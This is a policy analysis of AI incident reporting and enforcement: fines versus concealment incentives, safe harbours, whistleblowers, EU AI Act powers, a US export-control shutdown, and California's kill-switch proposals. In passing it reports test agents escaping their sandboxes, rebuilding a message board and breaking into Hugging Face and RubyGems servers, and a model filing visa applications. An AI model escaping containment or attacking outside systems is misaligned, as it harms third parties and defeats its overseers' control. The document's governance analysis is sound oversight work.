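Fines are rarely the only cost. Suppose the incident also costs the developer $20 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost business once officials know about it, whether the developer reports it or they discover it themselves. With a 30% chance of discovery, concealment under California's maximum fine has an expected cost of 30% of $21 million, or $6.3 million. That is less than the $20 million cost of reporting, so the developer stays silent. Under the EU's maximum, the expected cost of concealment is $456 million, so the developer reports. California's fine would lead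 it to report only if the chance of discovery were above about 95%, compared with about 1.3% for the EU's.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

A developer can make this choice only if it knows about the incident, which depends on how much it spent on monitoring beforehand. California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never discovers it can't miss the deadline.

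To add this earlier choice to the illustration, suppose monitoring costs $2 million and catches every incident. A developer that doesn't monitor has a 30% chance of incurring the $20 million in other costs, but it isn't fined for failing to report, because it didn't know about the incident. The table shows the expected cost of each choice when an incident occurs.

| Developer's choice | Fine of $1 million for silence | Fine of $1.5 billion for silence |
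|---|---|---|
| Monitor and report | $22 million | $22 million |
| Monitor and conceal | $8.3 million | $458 million |
| Don't monitor | $6 million | $6 million |

Not monitoring is the cheapest choice in both columns. With the small fine, it saves $2.3 million compared with the next cheapest choice, which is to monitor and conceal. With the large fine, a developer that monitors will report, and not monitoring saves $16 million compared with doing so. A larger fine for failing to report makes a company that monitors more likely to report what it finds, but it also gives the company more reason not to monitor.

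The illustration leaves out the main commercial reason to monitor, which is that a company may catch a fault before it does more harm. A developer that expects monitoring to save it more than $16 million in other ways would still monitor under the large fine. The fine is most likely to discourage monitoring where a failure mostly hurts other people, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server.

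Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same problem in a formal model of companies selling risky products. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of the information companies already have, but companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary because they can keep bad findings to themselves. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society when companies aren't liable for harm or are liable only for negligence. The difference disappears under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability would help less with AI near misses, because nobody can claim damages for them.

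*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing that risk less thoroughly.

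A government can respond by lowering the cost of reporting or raising the cost of not monitoring. In the illustration, monitoring and reporting would become the cheapest choice if the cost of reporting fell from $20 million to below $4 million. Alternatively, the government could fine developers $50 million for inadequate monitoring. If inspectors had a 40% chance of catching a developer that didn't monitor, that developer's expected cost would rise from $6 million to $26 million, more than the $22 million cost of monitoring and reporting.

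### Safe harbours and their exclusions

A full safe harbour removes the official penalty for whatever a company reports. The usual model is ASRS, the confidential scheme that NASA runs for the FAA. Its protection is narrower than many proposals to copy it suggest. Federal rules exclude accidents and criminal offences altogether. If the FAA learns of some other violation independently, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if:

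- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.

Under an equivalent rule for AI, OpenAI could have reported its agents' escapes in late May without fear of a fine, because they had not yet harmed anybody. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as an accident, which the rule would not protect. Protecting near misses but not accidents is sensible if the aim is early warning. Wei and Heim describe a consensus in the research that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses.

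A rule like this would probably work less well for AI developers than for pilots. Pilots who stray from an assigned altitude know that air traffic control may have noticed, so reporting protects them from a likely penalty. But a developer whose agent escapes on an internal server may be the only one who could ever know. Waiving fines also can't stop customers from leaving or victims from suing, and those losses may make up most of the $20 million in the illustration.

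Safe harbours could also let negligent companies escape penalties. A developer might switch off its monitors to save money, learn from a hospital that its agents have copied patient records, and report the incident the next morning. If the report brought complete immunity, this developer would be better off than a rival that had paid for proper monitoring.

Conditions like those of ASRS could help prevent this. A safe harbour for AI could exclude reckless conduct and repeat failures, and require the developer to repair the fault. If OpenAI had reported the May escapes, its protection would not have had to cover an attack in July by agents that had rebuilt the same message board.

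But each exclusion makes the protection less certain. It is debatable whether OpenAI was reckless to restart its tests in July, because the people who restarted them did not know about the earlier warning signs, so a lawyer advising the company that week could not have promised that the safe harbour applied. Exclusions based on facts that are easier to check, such as a missed deadline or a repair the company never made, would deter fewer honest reports than a test of recklessness.

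### A discount in place of immunity

Immunity may also be more than a government needs to offer. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) models people who have done something harmful and can either admit it or risk being caught by an inspector. As in the illustration, these people will admit it if the penalty for doing so is no higher than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught.

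Suppose the fine for a violation is $100 million and the chance of detection is 30%. A company that reports itself should pay $30 million, or slightly less. This deters violations almost as well as before, because the company already expected to lose $30 million on average, and the government doesn't have to investigate companies that report themselves. A company that dislikes risk also benefits, because it pays a known amount instead of risking a $100 million fine.

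The discount has to match how likely companies think they are to be caught. If a regulator thinks it catches half of all violations and asks for $50 million from companies that report, but companies think it catches 30%, they will not report. The model also assumes that people know what they have done and that an inspection always reveals the truth. A developer may not know what its agents did last week, and an inspector who reads the agents' logs may not be able to tell either. A discount for reporting therefore does nothing by itself to make a company look for violations.

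The EU offers weaker protection. Its Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing one does not in itself lead to a fine or liability. But the Commission can still investigate the facts in the report and fine the company for what it finds.

Bastians and Herbosch go a little further and suggest that the AI Office could announce that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring them rather than sanctioning them. OpenAI would not have qualified, because it reported the Hugging Face breach but not the RubyGems attack. The AI Office could easily introduce such a promise in guidance, but it could also easily withdraw it, and the promise would not stop a victim from suing.

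*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a kind of deposit for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay money in at the start and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. They would also receive other developers' safety information only if they contributed their own. Both ideas reward participation, but a developer that hides an incident can look the same as one that has had none, so it would get its deposit back too.

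Nobody knows how AI developers would respond to a safe harbour, so the pilot that GovAI recommends is a reasonable way to find out. Officials could compare how many incidents developers reported, and how soon, before and during the pilot. They would also need to check whether participants had become less careful, because the number of reports would not measure that.

### Reports as evidence in court

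Even if a regulator promises not to punish, a company may fear that someone else will use its report in a lawsuit. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. Physicians may not act as they say they would, and one who fears a personal lawsuit may behave differently from a company with a legal department. But the survey suggests that protection from regulators removes only part of the fear of reporting.

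Wei and Heim cite research on firms that may deliberately keep fewer records because they expect opponents to use them in court. Such a company could file every report on time and still have few records to show an investigator. LawAI proposes that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, which would address the destruction of records but not the decision never to create them.

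SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but its section on those reports doesn't bar their use in lawsuits. Lawmakers could add such a bar, but if it were too broad, a company could hide damaging facts from victims by putting them in a report. A better rule would protect only the report itself. If an AI agent copied a hospital's files, the hospital could still demand the original logs and internal messages, though it might need the report to know what to ask for.

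Some supporters of reporting think that fears of lawsuits, such as Thierer's, are mistaken. Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed reporting system reduces litigation risk. Her reasoning is that a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and one that took part in industry-wide safety monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have "documented evidence of due diligence".

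Neither Jeanmarie nor Thierer offered data, and settling the question would require comparing lawsuits against companies that did and did not report. Both could be right about different companies. A developer that reports a fault and repairs it has a record of taking care, but one that reports the same fault twice without repairing it has created proof that it knew. Jeanmarie's argument is strongest after an incident has become public, when a jury may compare a company that came forward with one that hid. It is less persuasive to a company that thinks nobody else will ever find out. The physicians' survey shows that many potential reporters share Thierer's prediction, but not whether that prediction is correct.

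### Late, false and incomplete reports

Penalties for late reports can discourage companies from reporting at all if they are as high as the penalties for silence. Suppose the developer in the illustration misses its deadline and the fine is $1.5 billion whether it reports late or never. Reporting late would cost it $1.52 billion for certain, while staying silent has an expected cost of $456 million, so it now has a reason to stay silent even though the same fine would have made it report on time. It would have a financial reason to report late only if the fine for lateness were below $436 million and it trusted the regulator to apply that lower fine.

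California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could impose a smaller penalty for reporting an incident late than for concealing it. But the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

A company can also report on time but leave out the worst facts, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in its misleading account of a 2023 crash. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. SB 53 already forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that were made in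 good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Because the ban is about catastrophic risk, it may not cover a misleading description of a smaller incident.

The good-faith exception protects a developer whose first explanation turns out to be wrong. A company that fears punishment for any mistake will have lawyers remove everything uncertain from its reports, including early guesses that might help other developers. Even with the exception, a company is safest if it reports little. Penalties for false statements therefore work better when the reporting form has specific questions, because it is easier to prove that an answer is false than that a summary is too brief.

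Auditors must also decide which reports to check. In a version of their model with several kinds of harmful act, Kaplow and Shavell found that the authority should most often examine people who admit to nothing, less often those who admit to something minor, and never those who admit to the most serious act, since they have nothing worse to hide. For AI, this would mean spending less time checking the honesty of a company that has just disclosed a disaster and more time checking companies that report only trivial faults or none. Investigators would still have to study the disaster to learn its cause.

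Officials may be tempted to inspect companies that report serious incidents more than companies that stay silent, because the reports attract their attention. If officials inspect only the most candid companies, other companies will notice and have less reason to report.

### A duty to detect

The most direct way to address deliberate ignorance is to make adequate monitoring a separate legal duty, as LawAI proposes for California. A developer that failed to monitor adequately would then break the law, even if nobody could prove that it knew about a particular incident.

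SB 53 already contains a weak version of this. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. But each developer writes its own framework, so the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise little. Promising to review every agent's logs daily creates a legal risk that promising "appropriate monitoring" mostly avoids.

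Until regulators adopt a monitoring standard, they might have to judge whether a developer's monitoring is reasonable by comparing it with other developers' monitoring. If all developers monitor their internal tests poorly, poor monitoring will look reasonable. An outside standard would solve this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* identifies the lack of standard monitoring requirements as a significant gap and offers its own guidelines as a start.

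A regulator could instead test how well developers detect escapes. An auditor might stage harmless escapes inside a developer's test environment, without warning the team that monitors it, and record how many the team catches and how quickly. This test would be harder to pass with paperwork. But developers might still tune their monitors to the kinds of escape that auditors usually stage, and the tests would provide little evidence about failures that nobody had thought to stage.

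Regulators who impose a duty to detect incidents also need to allow for honest failure. If they treated every missed incident as proof of bad monitoring, a company that reported an old incident it had just discovered would be admitting a violation. Anthropic found its model's visa applications months after the first one was made. A rule that punished it for the delay might have discouraged other companies from searching their old logs.

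### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection gives companies another reason to report, because it raises the chance that a hidden incident will be discovered. A company can't be sure that every employee who knows about an incident will stay quiet. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee in California is protected from retaliation for telling the authorities that a developer broke the law, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, making misleading statements and not following the published framework. Employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report catastrophic dangers, even if no law has been broken.

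A higher chance of discovery does not make up for a small fine. If whistleblowers raised that chance from 30% to 60% in the illustration, concealment under California's maximum fine would cost an expected $12.6 million, still less than the $20 million cost of reporting. Under the EU's maximum, the developer would have reported even without whistleblowers. Whistleblowers make the most difference when a company believes that its chance of being caught is close to zero. They can also reveal that a company has chosen not to monitor, which would not appear in any incident report.

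The protection has gaps that are likely to matter at AI companies. It covers employees but not contractors, whom developers often hire to attack their models in safety tests. Outside companies that run evaluations aren't protected either, so a developer could drop a testing firm for speaking up. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, but an employee can also sue for damages, and the employer bears much of the burden of proof in that suit.

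Employees also have to judge what the law covers. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the Hugging Face breach under SB 53 would have needed reasonable cause to believe it was a critical safety incident, and California's officials later decided it was not. The employee might have argued instead that the break-in itself was illegal, but few people would want to risk their jobs on a legal argument they had to work out alone. A lower reporting threshold would protect more whistleblowers without changing the whistleblower rules.

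SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees who deal with critical safety risks. The company must update the person who raised the concern every month and its board every quarter, which makes it harder for senior managers to avoid knowing about a problem. But LawAI found that employees need only good faith to use the channel, while protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports a sincere but poorly supported suspicion, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under SB 53 despite using the channel as the law intended.

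## The powers a government can use after an incident

Penalties for failing to report help a government learn of an incident, but responding to it takes other powers, from asking questions to having a model switched off. The European Union now has most of these powers over general-purpose models. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois only let those states fine developers. American federal agencies can recall a car or a medical device, but Congress has given none of them a comparable power over a language model.

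The table lists the powers from mildest to most severe.

| Power | European Commission, over general-purpose models | EU national authorities, over AI systems | AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Yes | Yes | Only the reports that the laws require | In regulated sectors |
| Inspection or evaluation | Yes | Yes | No | In regulated sectors |
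| Corrective action | Yes | Yes | No | In regulated sectors, or by settlement |
| Public warning | Not among its listed powers | Yes | No | In regulated sectors |
| Fine | Yes | Yes | Yes | In regulated sectors, and for some deception |
| Restriction or suspension | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in one country | No | Regulated products; models only through export controls |
| Withdrawal or recall | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in one country | No | Cars, medical devices and some other products |
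| Emergency shutdown order | No separate power | No separate power | Proposed in California | Proposed |

### Asking questions and testing the model

Article 91 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The Commission doesn't have to show that the provider has done anything wrong. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

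The Commission sets the deadline, so it can use this power to get information within days. But a company can hand over only what it has recorded or noticed.

Officials can also examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a page of its online guide to the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Before evaluating a model for compliance, it must find the company's documents insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (the interface that lets other software use it) or to the source code. It must state its reasons and set a deadline for providing access.

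The detailed rules for these evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft also let the Commission ask for model weights and access to the infrastructure hosting a model. Access to infrastructure matters in a case like the Hugging Face breach, because an evaluator with only an API could have tested how readily GPT-5.6 Sol attacks other computers, but could not have examined how a shared software service had connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

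An evaluation also needs a model that still runs. OpenAI's deactivated prototype no longer does, and the Act may not cover it anyway.

The three American state laws give officials the reports that developers must file, but no right to test a model.

### Corrections and warnings

If the provider of one of the most capable models offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the case by declaring that it sees no further grounds for action. It can then enforce the commitment without first establishing who was at fault. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI could have offered to let test agents contact only an approved list of sites. The Commission can't force a company to make such an offer.

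If there is no agreement, the European Commission can request measures under *Article 93*. It can demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level.

The Commission can also request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright. This clause omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. On a literal reading, the Commission can fine a provider for a missing incident report but can't use this clause to order the provider to file one. It could still request the same facts under Article 91.

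National authorities handle most other AI products. They use the AI Act together with the EU's general regulation on product surveillance, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Under Article 79 of the Act, an authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban the system from the national market. Other countries and the Commission then usually have three months to object.

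Until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems take effect, few rules apply to AI systems, so Article 79 is most useful against practices the Act prohibits outright.

American officials often use settlements to get companies to correct problems. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, such as hiding a known security weakness or exaggerating its safeguards. A company under investigation may settle by agreeing to change its conduct. But the FTC needs evidence of deception or unfairness, and a company that has been open about a dangerous model may not have deceived anyone.

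An authority can issue a public warning quickly, before it has proved who caused the harm. The EU's product regulation lets national authorities alert people at risk, and American regulators of cars and medical devices publish safety notices. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act don't mention warnings about general-purpose models, and the state AI laws provide only for anonymised annual summaries. A warning helps if readers can protect themselves, for instance by turning off a feature in their car. But the owner of a server that someone else's AI agents are attacking needs the technical details, which officials may have promised to keep confidential.

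### Fines

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave false information, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a measure requested under Article 93. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

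Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings, give it access to the file and consider its reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or reduce it but may also increase it, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website.

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can impose fines for violations involving AI systems. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations.

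American state penalties are much smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Both states' penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Illinois also relies on civil penalties.

The attorney general in each state must persuade a court, where the developer can defend itself. Victims can't sue over violations of New York's law, but they keep their rights under other laws. Older laws can also cover incidents that the new ones miss. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, although the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Merken and Scarcella say the US Justice Department could also use fraud, securities and computer-crime laws against a company that recklessly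 or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime.

A fine can make future incidents less likely, but even a very large one leaves the model running, so it doesn't help officials who need to stop an ongoing attack immediately.

### Taking a product off the market

The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal ends further supply, and recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. Unlike a request for mitigation, these requests don't require an evaluation first. The Commission can make them only where "necessary and appropriate", but it can skip the structured dialogue. On paper, it could therefore request a withdrawal soon after an incident.

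This power would be hard to enforce if the company refused to comply. The Commission has no means of switching off a model itself, and the Act's penalty for refusing is a fine at the end of the procedure described above. A large company with a valuable product could keep it running for months while it argued. A provider can also ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision, though the decision normally stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

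American regulators have more experience with recalls. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners, and repair the cars for free. If the company denies the defect, NHTSA can order a recall after investigating and giving the company a chance to respond, but it may have to prove the defect in court. For faulty driving software, the repair may be an update sent to every car over the internet.

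The FDA can order a company to immediately stop distributing a medical device and tell doctors to stop using it if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause death or serious harm. The company can have a hearing within ten days, and the FDA can turn the order into a recall only after that.

Neither agency can act against a model across all its uses. If a carmaker and a phone company use the same language model and it gives dangerous instructions in both products, NHTSA could have the car repaired but has no authority over the phone. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for medical use, so it could act against a program that reads scans but would struggle to act against a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

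Suspension is easiest where a company needs permission to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a robotaxi company's permit immediately if its cars endanger the public. The company then has to show that the cars are safe, whereas in a recall dispute the burden of proof is on the regulator. Frontier developers don't need a permit to train or run a model in California, so the state has no permit to suspend.

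### A shutdown through export law

Export controls can also force a model offline. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), and the company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

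This was much faster than any procedure in the EU's AI Act. Export rules let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls using them to restrict access to a model unprecedented.

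The letter's legal basis is weak, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to all foreign nationals and identified no such use. It also cited a power to place interim controls on new technology that is essential to national security.

Whether using a model counts as an export is a harder question. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department had previously said that the potential to access technology is not in itself a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

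The government could reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign company could put millions of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. The law review questions this, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled software even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a second reply, that individual answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help somebody build a cyberweapon. But the letter targeted the models and didn't mention particular answers. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

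A challenger has few ways to contest such a letter. The export-control statute exempts these decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies, so the challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

Export law is also badly suited to most AI incidents. It controls who may have access to a technology, but a model can cause harm without any foreigner using it. If the department had sent OpenAI a similar letter in early July, the agents in OpenAI's internal tests could still have continued towards Hugging Face. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign nationals may even exclude the researchers who could repair the fault. Tech Policy Press calls export controls a "blunt tool", and the department had to make exceptions for named organisations and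 for Anthropic's foreign staff before it lifted the remaining restrictions.

Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the idea. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### California's proposals

California is considering such a power. In a September executive order, Newsom asked whether the state should require a "kill switch" for frontier models. The recommendations came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with the emergency services office and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

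*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) outlines a framework in which the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to prepare plans for containing and shutting down their models, and an independent party would verify those plans. Outside testers would also examine models during training, development and deployment, using standards set by the state.

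The shutdown order would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). It is a last resort. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes several layers of intervention instead of a single switch. For example, a company might first cut its agents off from the internet, then stop the agents but leave the chatbot running, and turn off the whole model only if neither step worked.

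The order would have done little about the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing and never refused to stop them. The containment plans might have helped more. If an independent tester had asked OpenAI in June to find and stop every agent in a test, the tester could have discovered that the company was unable to. The result would depend on how demanding the test was, because turning off a known model on command is much easier than finding agents that have left their sandbox.

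Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that outside auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories that hire them. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors itself. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

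Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to set up a related register of AI auditors. A shutdown law could take effect sooner, but officials would have few approved experts to check a developer's account of an emergency.

Several other recommendations would strengthen the existing law:

- Developers would report most critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.
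- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compared a required shutdown mechanism to a fire extinguisher, which businesses must have even though they hope never to use it.

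Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, objects that the published summaries don't define "emergency", so whoever holds the power would have to define it under pressure. It makes the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three members of Congress outlined on 19 November. That bill would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The problem is real, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

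The other objection is that a shutdown requirement may be technically unworkable. SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, writes that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, and that critics called its requirements infeasible. Anthropic has since shown that a developer can turn off a model on its own servers within hours, so the objection now applies mainly to copies that the developer doesn't control.

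Whatever the trigger, a law that lets officials act on limited evidence should also make them justify the decision quickly. It could require a hearing within ten days, as the FDA's process does, or have an order lapse after a few days unless a judge renews it.

### A regime for national security

California's proposals add powers to an existing reporting law. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more complete design, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The design covers only extreme threats, such as an attack on the electricity grid, and has three phases.

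Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the developer has claimed that its model can't help a novice attack a substation, and a user gets such help, the developer has to report this even if no one loses power.

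**Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency coordinates containment where needed, which may include work outside the AI company, such as helping grid operators restore power. Response times vary widely among Ortega's precedents. American authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first attack on 11 September 2001, but the partial evacuation around Three Mile Island took about 56 hours to begin.

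**Hardening defences.** The agency investigates the root cause, with access to documents and the model. It can then require changes from every relevant developer, including those that had no incident. Nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, research led to new fire-safety rules for nuclear plants in 1980.

The largest difference between Ortega's agency and the laws in force is the agency's power to bind the whole industry. Under Article 93, the Commission addresses one provider at a time. If the Commission found in one company's tests that a shared software service lets agents communicate, it would have to approach every other company separately. Ortega's agency could require all of them to check for the same fault.

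The design has weaknesses that Ortega partly acknowledges. Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible in their safety arguments, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each argument before release and require certain broad claims. The proposal does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. It also focuses on publicly deployed systems, so it would not cover an attack by an internal prototype unless lawmakers extended it to internal use.

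### Where an order stops working

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, a government can tell the company to remove the files and ask websites that host them to do the same, which prevents some new downloads. But it can't retrieve the copies people already have, and the developer can't force an update to those copies the way a carmaker can with driving software. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. The same problem arises if somebody steals the weights, or if a model copies itself elsewhere before the order arrives.

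Officials who want to control an open-weight model have to act before it is published. After that, they can only pursue the people who misuse it, ask cloud companies to stop running it, and help likely victims protect themselves. Ortega does not settle how the incident regime should apply to such models, but suggests that whoever hosts one might have to report incidents.

Switching off a model that its developer does control can also cause harm. Anthropic said the June order affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that such models may be part of internal tools, autonomous agents and systems that pass data automatically. If a hospital used one to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown could delay care for patients who had nothing to do with the incident.

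Switching off a model does more harm when more people depend on it, so officials will hesitate longest over the most widely used models. They could reduce the harm by restricting one dangerous function, giving essential users time to change over, or asking the company to go back to an older version. A hospital that has already tested a substitute will suffer less, but few organisations will pay for a spare they may never need. If someone is using the model to attack a power grid, there may be no time for any of these measures.

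Jurisdiction also limits what a government can do. California has an unusual advantage because, according to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based there. The state could enforce an order against their managers and property. It would have much less power over a developer in Beijing, and a company might dispute California's right to control servers in Texas.

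The Commission's power also ends at the EU's border. According to the definitions in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, restricting a model means restricting its supply on the EU market. A provider could comply fully and keep selling the model elsewhere, and an agent running on it in an American data centre could still break into a server in Paris.

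## Matching the power to the incident

Officials who hold several powers have to choose one, often before they know the facts. Under responsive regulation, they should start gently and adjust to how the company behaves, while under risk-based regulation they should consider how much harm is likely. The legal principle of proportionality limits what they may do under either approach.

### The pyramid of sanctions

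The American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite set out the first theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture a regulator's powers as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the broad base because the regulator should use it most often. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of the company's licence, and the tip is permanent loss of the licence. The regulator normally starts at the base, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once the company cooperates.

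Mild sanctions work when severe ones can follow. A company can safely ignore a warning letter from a regulator that can do nothing else, but if the letter could eventually lead to the loss of its licence, the company is better off complying. A regulator that can only revoke licences is also weak. It will rarely close a business over a small fault, since customers, workers and courts would object, and companies know this. Penalties between a warning and revocation make the threat of revocation believable.

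The pyramid is based on a repeated game between a company and its regulator. In each round, the company either complies with the rules or evades them, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. If they met only once, the company would save money by evading, and the regulator would do best to be strict. Both would end up worse off than if the company had complied and the regulator had been flexible. When they expect to meet again, the regulator can reward the company with flexibility while it complies, and be strict after it evades until it complies again.

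Suppose evasion saves a company $5 million once, but strict supervision then costs it $2 million a year for three years. Evasion would lose the company $1 million overall, so it complies. A start-up that expects to run out of money within a year would pay for only one year of supervision and gain $3 million, so it has no such reason to comply. The theory fits the few leading AI developers, which will deal with the same regulators for years, but the regulator also has to notice when they evade the rules.

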